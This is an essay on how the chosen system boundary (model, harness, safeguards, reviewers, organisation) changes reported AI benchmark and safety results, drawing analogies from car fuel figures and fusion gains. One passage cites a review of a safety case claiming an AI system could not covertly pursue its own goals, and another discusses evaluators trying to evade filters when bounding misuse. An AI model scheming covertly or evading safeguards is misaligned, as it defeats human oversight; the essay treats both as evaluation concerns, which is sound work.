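# Where to draw the system boundary when reporting AI capability and safety results

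## What a system boundary is and which layers an AI result can include

A system boundary separates what a reported result counts as part of the system from what it leaves out. Engineers draw one when they quote an efficiency, and AI researchers draw one when they publish a test score or a safety finding, though often without mentioning it. Where the boundary is drawn can greatly change the result. In December 2022, a fusion experiment at a US laboratory released more energy than the laser delivered to the target, but only about a hundredth of the energy the laser drew from the grid. AI tests usually involve a trained network running inside a good deal of other software, with people around both. A reported percentage may describe the network alone, the network and its software, or the network, software and people working together in a company.

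### A car on the test stand and on the road

Fuel economy is a familiar ratio of this kind, dividing litres burned by distance driven. Every new car in the European Union has an official figure from a laboratory test, which runs the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Since 2021, new cars have also carried a device that records how much fuel they burn on real roads. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) compared the two. Petrol cars registered in 2021 averaged 6.38 litres per 100 km in the laboratory and 7.89 on the road, a gap of 23.7%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the sample held about 7% of that year's new cars and leaned towards heavy ones. Both figures can be right. The laboratory figure is good for comparing two cars under equal conditions, and the road figure is better for estimating a fuel bill.

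A system boundary determines what gets credit for the output, which inputs count, and which conditions someone outside the system has to supply. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, illustrate how much each of these matters. Their official fuel figure counts every kilometre the car drives, including those on the battery, but the only input it counts is fuel, not electricity from the mains. It is also based on an expected share of electric driving, which requires the owner to charge often. Owners charged much less than expected. Hybrids registered in 2021 burned 5.94 litres per 100 km on the road, compared with an official 1.69. Their carbon dioxide emissions on the road were 23% lower than those of conventional cars, rather than 73% lower as the official figures indicated.

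Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives emissions of 145 g of carbon dioxide per km on the road and 24 g in the official test for hybrids registered in 2024. The 2021 figures were about 139 g and 40 g. The samples differ, but emissions in the test seem to have fallen a great deal while emissions on the road have not.

An AI score raises the same three questions. If a program solves a task, does the credit go to the trained network or to the software that supplied it with the right file? Do the inputs include the failed attempts, the computing bill and the hour an engineer spent on setup? Who provided the clear task description and the working test machine?

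### From the model outwards

An AI result can include six layers, from the inside out: the model, the sampling settings and number of attempts, the harness and its tools, the safeguards, the human operators and checkers, and the organisation and setting of use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, outlines a task that can illustrate all six. An AI has to repair a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

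The model is the trained network alone, which turns an input into an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines it as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. Under the paper's test, a component is part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. This excludes standing instructions and a searchable document store but includes a small add-on produced by further training. Filters are harder to classify because some of them are also trained networks. It seems simplest to classify those by their function and count any network that screens another network's output as a safeguard.

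In the login repair, the model receives the faulty code and produces a proposed change as text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model has no memory between calls and cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It can only output a request that other software carries out.

Companies use the terms "model" and "system" more loosely. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product. A result for the model alone may not be obtainable. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, offers no model-only ranking because an outsider testing a closed model cannot control everything about how the provider's servers run it.

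The next layer is the sampling settings and the number of attempts. A language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, and settings such as temperature control how often a less likely piece is chosen. Attempts at the same task therefore differ. Suppose the model repairs the login page in 75% of attempts, each independent of the others. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, though that figure is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Evaluators call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

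Published scores contain this layer too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, which graders score by running each project's tests. Anthropic reported 77.2% on it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, averaged over ten trials. The company also published a figure of 82%. For that one, as R&D World describes the method, it ran several attempts in parallel, threw out those that broke visible tests and let a separate scoring model pick among the rest. The tests and the scoring model did part of the work behind the 82%. (OpenAI, which released the benchmark, argued in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that contamination had spoiled it, so its scores now serve better as examples of accounting than as a ranking of current models.)

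The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around a model that builds its prompts, gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when to retry or stop. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, divides it into three procedures. The first selects what the model sees, the second carries out the model's response and updates the state of the task, and the third checks whether to stop or repeat the cycle. Under this definition, an agent is a pair (m, h) of a model and a harness.

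Anthropic published a run of this cycle by an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a different bug. The model wrote a script that reproduced the fault, ran it, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted its repair after 12 steps. Without a tool for running code, it would have had to submit a guess. A model's score can therefore depend on its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites one model that scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. The evaluation harness is separate software that hands out the tasks and grades the answers, and it is normally outside the system under test.

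Researchers disagree on where this layer begins. *MedicalHarness* puts sampling settings and retry rules inside the harness. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups temperature, tools and computing budget as "operational context", separate from the identity of the system. The classification matters little as long as whoever reports the result states the settings.

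Safeguards are protections added around a model, such as input and output filters, access rules and monitoring. For the login repair, they might confine the agent to a copy of the code or require approval before it accesses a live server. A filter might also block the job, since a request about getting past a password check can look like an attack. A safeguard can therefore make the product safer while lowering its capability score, and tests with the filters on and off measure different systems.

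A deployed configuration is one particular model, harness, set of safeguards and set of permissions, as used in one setting. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the invented example of a customer-support agent with one build of a model, one prompt, one snapshot of the company's documents, a refund tool and two controls on the server, assessed over 90 days. If the company changes the prompt, it has a new configuration, and anyone who applies the old result to it must argue that the result still holds.

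People form the next layer. They write the bug report about the login page, may answer the agent's questions, and review the repair before it goes into the product. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined that review. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. One reason is that maintainers ask for more than working code. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark built on maintainers' review comments, gives the example of a patch that does what the bug report asked but breaks compatibility with other software. The agents in METR's study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism,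 as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they could do. A boundary that included a reviewer's comments and a second try might give a higher figure, but it would also have to count the reviewer's time.

The outermost layer is the organisation and setting of use: the release process that carries the repair to customers, the managers who decide how much checking it gets, and the regulator who may ask about it afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) suggests that results don't necessarily get more accurate as the boundary moves outwards. It re-measured 30 fixes for slow software that coding agents had written and maintainers had accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement, by the study's criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. A maintainer's acceptance is a useful output of this wider system, but it does not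 establish that the software got faster. Similarly, a company can ship the login repair while the login page still lets in unauthorised users.

### Which layer is the right one

No layer is correct for every purpose, because each boundary supports a different claim about the login page. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call the boundary "relative" in safety assurance: the system under examination may be a model alone or an agent with its harness and guardrails, and that whole system can become one component of a larger one.

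| Boundary drawn around | A claim the result could support |
|---|---|
| The model | Given the faulty code, the model can write a correct change |
| … plus settings and attempts | It does so in 75% of attempts, or at least once in three |
| … plus harness and tools | The agent finds the fault, repairs it and passes the tests |
| … plus safeguards | It still does so with the filters and permissions that customers get |
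| … plus operators and checkers | A maintainer accepts the repair after a stated amount of review |
| … plus organisation and setting | This company now closes such faults sooner, or for less money |

A narrow boundary is legitimate when the person reporting the result states it and it fits the claim. A developer choosing between two models for an existing harness needs each model's score in that harness, not information about maintainers. It is a mistake to treat a result from the upper rows of the table as support for a claim in the lower ones.

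### Three ways to get the boundary wrong

Reports often leave the boundary unstated. A results table labels each row with a model's name, so readers reasonably take the numbers as facts about the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes readers taking the same kind of number as a property of the model, a sign of progress in the field, or a guide to which agent to deploy. The number may be accurate, and a sentence or two stating the boundary would fix the problem.

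Disclosing the system boundary behind each result does not make results with different boundaries comparable. Suppose a rival model scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per bug. It would look three points worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82%, but nearly two points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%. Even if the setup behind every figure were fully disclosed, the first comparison would be poor because only the 82% result used parallel attempts and a scoring model. The same problem occurs when researchers test one configuration and draw a conclusion about another. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this criticism of an argument that a Google DeepMind system could not covertly pursue goals of its own. The argument dealt largely with the base model plus human oversight, whereas the system in use would also have memory,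 tools and permissions.

The hardest fault for outsiders to detect is a system boundary chosen after the results are known. Suppose an evaluator tests ten equally good configurations, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best score will be, on average, about one and a half points above the true value. If the evaluator then reports that configuration as "the system", some of its apparent ability is luck, and readers can't detect this from its description.

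Choosing a configuration after the scores are known need not mislead readers if the report gives both scores and the reason for the choice. Anthropic reported 77.2% as the main figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and disclosed that a configuration with a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) had reached 78.2%. It kept the lower figure because problems with its service had involved the longer context. Choosing beforehand is safer. *IBIB* allows an evaluator to enter a combination of models as one system only if the evaluator declares in advance which model will handle each set of tests. Otherwise, the evaluator could wait for the scores, assign each set of tests to the model that did best on it, and publish the combined scores under a single name.

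## Fusion breakeven: how one experiment yields several different gains

AI evaluators have few agreed names for results at the different layers of a system, from the model out to the organisation using it. Fusion researchers have agreed names for their energy gains, which are the energy released by fusion reactions divided by the energy put in. The name of each gain depends on which energy they count as input. Breakeven usually means a gain of one, but newspapers, officials and some physicists have confused the different gains for years.

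Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The experiments with the highest gains use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and heat them to around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The heating takes energy before fusion releases any.

### Where each gain draws its boundary

Wurzel and Hsu (2021) define four gains in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. Fuel gain, which has the narrowest boundary, divides the fusion energy by the heating energy that the fuel absorbs, so laser light reflected before reaching the fuel does not count as an input.

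Scientific gain is the same fusion energy divided by all the heating energy delivered to the plasma or, in a laser experiment, to the target. The boundary is roughly the wall of the vacuum vessel. Scientific gain equals fuel gain multiplied by the fraction of the delivered energy that the fuel absorbs. Wurzel and Hsu put that fraction at about 0.9 for machines that hold the plasma with magnets, and at 0.009 for laser experiments that heat the fuel indirectly, with X-rays. Researchers on magnetic machines often write Q for either gain, which does little harm because the two are close, but for an indirect laser experiment they differ by a factor of about 110.

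Wall-plug gain is the fusion energy divided by the electrical energy drawn to run the experiment, so the system boundary extends out to the electricity supply. It equals scientific gain multiplied by the heating efficiency, which is the share of that electricity that reaches the vessel as heating energy.

Engineering gain is the electricity a power plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to run itself. This changes the output as well as the input, since heat counts only after a turbine has turned it into electricity. Breakeven also moves from one to zero, because a plant with an engineering gain of zero generates just enough electricity to run itself.

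Not everyone uses these names. *Lessons from fusion ignition and the implications for fusion energy science* (Hurricane, 2023) calls scientific gain "target gain" and uses "engineering gain" for fusion energy divided by the energy the facility consumes, which Wurzel and Hsu call wall-plug gain. A reader who knows only the name of a gain may therefore assume the wrong boundary.

### The December 2022 shot

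The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about a centimetre long, called a hohlraum. The cylinder's walls turn the light into X-rays, which blast away the outside of a fuel capsule about two millimetres across. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inwards, compressing and heating the fuel.

Energy is lost at every step between the laser's power supply and the fuel. Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's laser fusion programme, gives an energy budget for the facility's experiments. The capacitor banks that power the laser hold 300 to 400 megajoules (MJ). Between 1 and 1.9 MJ enters the target as laser light, 150 to 250 kilojoules (kJ) reaches the capsule as X-rays, and 10 to 20 kJ ends up in the fuel. Each of these amounts can be the denominator of a gain.

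On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 MJ and the fuel released 3.15 MJ. *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* (Cartlidge) reports that the laser needs around 400 MJ of electrical energy to produce about 2 MJ of light.

| Gain | Energy counted as input | Value for 3.15 MJ of fusion energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | About 18 kJ absorbed by the fuel | About 170 |
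| Scientific gain | 2.05 MJ of laser light | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain | 300 to 400 MJ of electrical energy | About 0.01 |
| Engineering gain | The facility generates no electricity | Does not apply |

The 18 kJ is an estimate that applies Wurzel and Hsu's typical absorption of 0.9% to this shot. The electrical input is uncertain too. Hurricane's range covers only the energy stored in capacitors, excluding any charging losses and the building's other consumption, so a meter on the whole site would presumably show more. The choice within that range hardly matters for this shot, since the wall-plug gain is 0.0105 with 300 MJ and 0.0079 with 400 MJ.

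Generating electricity from the experiment's heat would have recovered less than 1% of the electricity the laser used. The fusion energy and the laser energy together come to 5.2 MJ of heat, and a steam plant that turned 40% of it into electricity would have returned about 2 MJ.

None of the four gains accounts for the cost of the target. Cartlidge puts the cost of each target, made from gold and synthetic diamond, at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a power plant could afford a few tens of cents at most. A plant would also need several targets every second, whereas the facility fires about once a day. An investor comparing fusion companies would want to know target costs and firing rates as well as the gains.

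### The record since then

The National Ignition Facility set its current record on 7 April 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* reports 2.08 MJ of laser energy in and 8.6 MJ of fusion energy out, a scientific gain of 4.13. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, a presentation by the facility's director, gives 2.05 MJ of laser energy and a gain of 4.2 for the same shot, a negligible difference. If the input is instead the 300 to 400 MJ of electrical energy, the wall-plug gain was between 0.02 and 0.03.

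The record still stood in March 2026, when *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) covered the facility's annual users' meeting, and no higher yield seems to have emerged since. One reason may be that the laboratory lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ as a precaution, because debris was damaging the final optics. In February 2026, Brunton planned to return to 2.05 MJ in the last quarter of the fiscal year and to consider 2.2 MJ the year after. An upgrade due to start operating in 2032 should raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ and the fusion yield above 30 MJ. Even 30 MJ would be a tenth of 300 MJ.

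A record is also the best of several attempts. The same improved target design had produced 5 MJ in February 2025, with a gain of 2.4. The laboratory attributes the jump to 4.13 in April to a better-made target and improved delivery of the laser pulse. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, count eight shots with a scientific gain above one by May 2025. Anyone planning an experiment around the facility's output would need the spread of gains across those eight shots, since only one reached 4.13.

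### The breakeven of 2013

On 28 September 2013, nine years before the December 2022 shot, a shot at the same facility released about 14 kJ of fusion energy. This was more than the fuel had absorbed, so the fuel gain was greater than one. The laser had delivered about 1.8 MJ, so the broader scientific gain was 0.008.

*Confusion plagues fusion news from the National Ignition Facility in California* (Physics Today, 2013) describes how the press covered the result. Some outlets, including the BBC, correctly compared the energy released with the energy absorbed by the fuel, and NBC News added that the output was nowhere near the 1.8 MJ from the laser. But Engineering.com put "net energy" in its headline, and *Petroleum News* wrote that the reaction had generated more energy than it took to cause it. *National Journal* wrote that the target had emitted more energy than it "received" from the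 lasers, when it should have said "absorbed", an error that changes the denominator by a factor of more than a hundred. A US government shutdown that October cut reporters off from the laboratory's scientists and press officers while they were covering the story, which probably added to the confusion.

Some accounts of the result called it "scientific breakeven". *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, a note written after the announcement, objected that laser fusion researchers had for 40 years used the phrase only for a gain of about one measured against the energy entering the reaction chamber. It cited Livermore's own publications as evidence, including a 2007 report by the head of the facility's project. By that definition, the experiment fell short of breakeven by a factor of about 125.

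The fuel-gain result was still good physics. The reactions were releasing energy comparable to the energy that had heated the fuel, and further progress built on that. Between the 2013 shot and the December 2022 shot, scientific gain rose about two-hundredfold while the laser energy rose by less than a fifth. The problem was announcing a fuel gain under a name that readers, including other physicists, associated with a wider boundary.

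### What a power plant would need

A formula in Wurzel and Hsu's 2021 paper connects scientific gain to the electricity a plant could sell. Suppose the plant uses an amount of electricity P to run itself. The heating system turns a fraction h of it into heating energy at the vessel, so the plasma receives h × P. Fusion releases Q times that amount, where Q is the scientific gain. The heating energy does not disappear, and it leaves the plasma as heat along with the fusion energy. The total heat is therefore h × P × (Q + 1). A generator converts a fraction c of this heat into electricity. Subtracting the P that the plant used, and dividing by P, gives:

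engineering gain = c × h × (Q + 1) − 1

Setting the engineering gain to zero gives the scientific gain at which the plant covers its own electricity use:

Q = 1 / (c × h) − 1

A conventional steam cycle has a conversion efficiency, c, of about 0.4. The heating efficiency, h, varies far more between designs.

| Heating system | Heating efficiency | Scientific gain needed to cover the plant's own use |
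|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility's present laser | 0.5% to 0.7% | About 365 to 490 |
| Laser for a power plant, as Wurzel and Hsu assume | 10% | 24 |
| Best modern diode-pumped laser | 20% | 11.5 |
| Magnetic machine | 70% | About 2.6 |

A scientific gain of 4 would be more than enough for a magnetic plant to cover its own power use, but far too little for a laser plant. Comparing two fusion projects by scientific gain alone is misleading unless their heating systems are about equally efficient.

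A plant that generated only enough electricity to run itself would not be worth building. Wurzel and Hsu suggest, as a rule of thumb, that scientific gain multiplied by heating efficiency should be at least 10, which corresponds to an engineering gain of about 3. A laser plant with 10% efficiency would need a scientific gain of 100. For magnetic machines they assume an efficiency of at least 50%, and at 50% the required gain is 20. Riccardo Betti, a laser fusion physicist at the University of Rochester, told Cartlidge that even with lasers that are 20% efficient, a plant would need gains of at least 50 to 100.

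Wall-plug gain makes the designs easier to compare because it includes the efficiency of the heating system. When each plant generates just enough electricity to run itself, the laser with 10% efficiency has a wall-plug gain of 2.4 and the magnetic machine has 1.8. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the term "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, for a wall-plug gain of one. Michael Campbell, a former director of the National Ignition Facility, called the December 2022 shot a "Wright Brothers moment", though its wall-plug gain was 0.01. An experiment with a wall-plug gain of one would still consume more electricity than a steam plant could make from the experiment's heat.

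Scientific gain above one is therefore not sufficient for net electricity, and a counterexample from Wurzel and Hsu shows that it is not strictly necessary either. Their hypothetical plant has a heating efficiency of 0.9, a conversion efficiency of 0.95 and a scientific gain of only 0.5. If it uses 100 MW of electricity, 90 MW reaches the plasma and fusion adds 45 MW. The generator receives 135 MW of heat and makes about 128 MW of electricity, leaving 28 MW to sell. The plant recovers most of the energy it uses for heating, so it needs only a modest amount of fusion to produce a surplus.

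With an ordinary steam cycle, the same plasma would yield 54 MW of electricity and the plant would lose 46 MW. The counterexample depends on a conversion efficiency of 0.95, far above that of any steam cycle. Efficiencies above 0.8 might be possible with fuels that release nearly all their energy in charged particles, whose motion a plant could turn directly into electricity. Deuterium and tritium release about four-fifths of their energy in neutrons, which carry no charge. So, at least with that fuel, the counterexample illustrates a problem with the metric's logic but does not describe a workable plant.

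### ITER's 50 megawatts

ITER, an international project under construction in southern France, is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Its goal is to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating power, a scientific gain of 10. For years, its publicity tended to omit the words "fusion" and "heating". The project's press fact page listed 500 MW of output for 50 MW of input, "or ten times the amount of energy put in". Norbert Holtkamp, then the project's second-in-command, went further at a 2009 conference, saying that ITER would produce at least ten times the power needed to operate it.

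Steven Krivit, who writes for the website New Energy Times, has collected many such statements in *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives* and has pressed the project to correct them. The English press page changed a month after he published a critical article in October 2017. The new text described 50 MW injected into the tokamak to heat the plasma, and 500 MW of fusion power. In October 2019, the French page still gave the output as ten times the power received.

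ITER's website had described an older machine in the same way. It said that JET, a European tokamak in England, had generated 70% of its "input power". The corrected version specifies that in a 1997 experiment, the heating systems supplied 24 MW to the plasma and fusion released 16 MW. JET's 2023 record of 69 MJ is for fusion energy released in one experiment, not for gain. In their update, Wurzel and Hsu put the scientific gain of that shot at 0.37, well below that of the 1997 experiment. The later experiments aimed at long pulses, not high gain.

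*ITER's net loss* (Krivit, 2023), a letter to *Physics Today*, counts the electricity used by the whole plant. Supplying the 50 MW of heating would take 150 MW of electricity. Refrigerators for liquid helium, water pumps, vacuum pumps and other equipment would take at least another 150 MW. On Krivit's figures, ITER would use at least 300 MW of electricity while producing 500 MW of fusion power.

Dividing 500 by 300 gives a wall-plug gain of 1.7. But subtracting 300 from 500 and reporting a surplus of 200 MW would be wrong. Although both figures are in megawatts, the 500 MW is heat and the 300 MW is electricity, and most of the heat would be lost in any conversion to electricity.

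In his letter, Krivit says that a reactor designed like ITER, with a generator attached, would have a net loss of 80 MW of electricity "at best". He does not show the calculation, but the number fits a 40% conversion of 550 MW (the fusion power plus the heating power), which would produce 220 MW of electricity against 300 MW used. Converting one-third of the 500 MW of fusion power instead gives a loss of about 130 MW. Elsewhere Krivit describes the net output of the whole reactor as zero. Bernard Bigot, who then ran ITER, gave a different figure to a French Senate committee in 2021. He said the plasma would give ten times the heat injected, but the ratio would be between three and five once compressors and other equipment were counted. That implies consumption of 100 to 170 MW, though it is unclear what he included.

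Wurzel and Hsu make a good case for scientific gain as the better measure of remaining physics risk. They argue that it captures all the losses that come from plasma physics and excludes those from the equipment outside. Fuel gain would understate the risk because it ignores the energy lost between the laser and the fuel, which is a large part of what makes indirect laser fusion hard. Wall-plug gain would overstate it by including losses from heating equipment that could be replaced without changing the plasma. The inefficiency of the National Ignition Facility's old laser is therefore poor evidence against the physics of an implosion. Diode-pumped lasers might reach 20% efficiency, about 30 to 40 times that of the facility's laser, though nobody has yet built one on the scale that fusion needs.

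Neither machine was designed to be a power plant. As Hurricane told Cartlidge, the National Ignition Facility was never meant to demonstrate practical fusion energy. Its main purpose is to provide data for maintaining US nuclear weapons without test explosions. The two sides in the ITER dispute hardly differ over that machine's purpose, and Krivit agrees that its designers never intended it to produce net electricity.

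They disagree about how to describe it, and Krivit has the stronger argument. A scientific gain of 10 is a reasonable goal for an experiment, but it does not mean that ITER will produce ten times the power needed to operate it. People inside the project also misunderstood this. Neil Calder, its spokesman from 2008 to 2010, told Krivit that he had not known his statements were inaccurate and that senior staff had advised him the reactor would consume 50 MW. Johannes Schwemmer, director of the European agency that supplies parts for ITER, wrote in 2018 that the gain of 10 should be linked only to the plasma, so that no one could mistake it for the plant's energy balance.

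Stating the system boundary takes only a few words. At a public event in June 2026, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, described the 2022 breakthrough as producing more fusion energy than the laser energy required to drive the experiment. A listener might still wonder how much electricity the laser used, but would know that the comparison excluded it.

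### A threshold fixed in 1997

The word "ignition" could easily have caused the same confusion as "scientific breakeven". Physicists have used it for several different conditions, most of them involving a plasma that heats itself faster than it loses heat. In 1997, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the plans for the National Ignition Facility and had to say what the facility was supposed to achieve. A footnote in the review defined ignition as a fusion energy output greater than the laser energy arriving at the target assembly, which included the hohlraum in experiments that heat the capsule with X-rays.

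The last provision became decisive 24 years later, on 8 August 2021, when a shot released about 1.3 MJ of fusion energy from 1.9 MJ of laser light. The capsule absorbed only about 250 kJ, so the gain was about 5 measured at the capsule but about 0.7 measured at the hohlraum. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *At the Threshold of Ignition* (2022) reported the yield as about 70% of the Academies' goal.

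The laboratory had reasons to declare ignition, since it had planned to reach it by 2012 and respected outsiders were willing to say the shot had done so. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* (2021) quotes Campbell, who thought the shot had achieved ignition by most scientific measures. Stephen Bodner, a persistent critic of the facility, called it close enough for him. The laboratory still did not declare ignition, because the shot had not met the 1997 definition. The magazine revised the article's opening sentence on the day of publication to make that clear.

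Campbell had a point on physical grounds. The August 2021 shot ignited the hot spot at the centre of the fuel, and the burn began to spread into the colder fuel around it, as Wurzel and Hsu's update confirms. The main text of the Academies' review describes ignition as a state in which the first fusion reactions set off more before the fuel flies apart. The Academies seem to have expected the facility to reach this state and the energy threshold in the footnote more or less together, but the August shot reached ignition in this sense without meeting the threshold. The threshold, chosen decades earlier, turned out to be an imperfect proxy for what people cared about.

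The committee's definition was still useful because it was chosen before construction began, so nobody could adjust it to suit the result. It was also the stricter choice, since it counted all the laser energy. The capsule absorbs only part of that energy, so a gain measured there is always higher. Without the definition, the laboratory could have picked from several respectable ones in August 2021, and outsiders would have had trouble telling whether it had chosen the one that best described the physics or the one that the shot had passed. The wait was also informative. *Achieving Fusion Ignition on the National Ignition Facility* (Herrmann, 2023) describes attempts to repeat the August shot. One in October 2021 produced just 0.4 MJ, and the main cause of the lower yields across the series was capsule material mixing into the fuel because of defects in the targets. The team then used a thicker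 capsule and more laser energy, and in December 2022 it passed the threshold with a gain of 1.5.

Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, could then write that the facility had met all definitions of ignition. NIF scientists still date ignition differently. Hurricane puts it in August 2021, defining it as the tipping point at which the plasma's self-heating runs away. Herrmann puts it in December 2022, with an asterisk leading to the 1997 definition. Both state their definitions, so a reader can accept both dates.

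## Choosing the boundary that the claim needs

The committee that defined ignition in 1997 started from the laser's purpose, but people who report AI results often run a test first and then decide what to claim from the score. "The model scored 80%" can end up supporting a ranking, a forecast, a purchase and a safety decision, and those need different boundaries.

Evaluators can choose the boundary by starting from the claim. Before running the test, they write the claim as a full sentence and name the decision that someone will base on it. They then check, for each layer of the system, whether changing it could reverse that decision. If it could, they have to mention the layer in the claim, either as part of the system or as a condition of the test.

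Suppose a software team is considering replacing model A with model B in a coding agent it already runs. "Model B is better at fixing bugs" is too vague to test. The team will keep its harness and pay for every attempt, so it needs a claim closer to "in our harness, with one attempt per bug, model B fixes more of last month's bugs than model A for the same money". A researcher asking whether AI will soon fix most bugs unaided would instead look for the best harness available.

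### Four purposes

| Purpose | Hold fixed | Maximise | Leave as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Tasks, harness, attempts and budget | Nothing, unless one rule lets every model do so | The model |
| Forecasting what AI can do | New tasks and a stated budget | Harness, tools and attempts, by general methods | Nothing |
| Buying a product | The buyer's tasks, staff and budget | Nothing | Model, harness, safeguards and permissions |
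| Bounding misuse | The misuser's assumed access, skill and money | Harness, tools, attempts and, where access allows, further training | Safeguards that the misuser cannot remove |

A ranking should treat all models alike, either by running them in identical software or by applying one rule to all of them, such as using each model at its highest reasoning effort setting. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the second method, ranking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "at their top effort settings". Ranking models at equal cost might change the order. In the same tests, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

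Forecasters want to know what AI can do once people have learned to use it well, so they need a lot of elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance in a test through methods such as better prompts, more tools and repeated attempts. Good harness ideas spread, and some end up inside the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing its benchmark of unfamiliar games, gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1. A forecaster who had tested only bare models would have missed what later models could do. The tasks should be new to the system, though, or the score may reflect what its builders already knew about them. Filters that block the task should also be switched off, because they hide ability.

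A buyer gets the whole product, including its filters and permission limits, and should test it that way on their own work. If the vendor's engineers spend a week tuning the harness for the trial, the result describes the product with their help, which is fine if the contract includes that help.

A claim about the most a misuser could do with a model requires the most elicitation, because a determined misuser will keep trying after an ordinary evaluator has stopped. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Four weeks later, NVIDIA (2026) reported that the same model had scored 100% using NVIDIA's own agent system, AVO. The two scores may come from different sets of games. Even so, anyone who had presented 30% as the most that Opus 5 could achieve would have had to withdraw the claim within a month.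 These games are harmless, but an evaluator testing a model's ability to break into computers could also mistake the score from one setup for the model's limit.

No test can establish the most a model can do. An evaluator can report the highest score obtained, the effort that went into obtaining it, and whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. If scores were still rising, the model's limit is higher than the reported score. Whether to test with safeguards on depends on how a misuser would access the model. Someone using it through a company's website has to get past its filters, so the test should leave them on and include serious attempts to evade them. Someone who has downloaded the model can run it without filters.

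### Games without instructions

In a 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, two of these purposes conflicted. The benchmark consists of 135 small games, each shown on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. Human testers solved every game the first time they encountered it. When the benchmark came out in March, every leading AI model scored below 1%.

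The score measures how efficiently an AI completes levels, not the share of games it wins. For each level the AI completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a good human tester needed by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so an AI can reason for any length of time without lowering its score.

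ARC Prize released 25 of the games to the public and kept the rest private. It uses 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models through their APIs. For the official leaderboard, every model received the same five-sentence prompt and no tools, and ARC Prize announced in the paper that official scores would not use a harness.

A thin layer of software, called a harness, still had to show the model each new grid, pass its moves to the game and control how much of the past it could see. How the harness handled the past mattered a great deal. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write out private reasoning before they reply. The official harness kept the replies but discarded the reasoning after each move. On its next turn, the model could see its past moves and any brief notes in its replies, but not the plan behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again.

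The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. One public game has a level that takes about 50 actions, and ARC Prize lets an AI take up to five times as many actions as a human before stopping it. A model could lose the record of its first discoveries while still playing a level of that length.

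### Two settings and three scores

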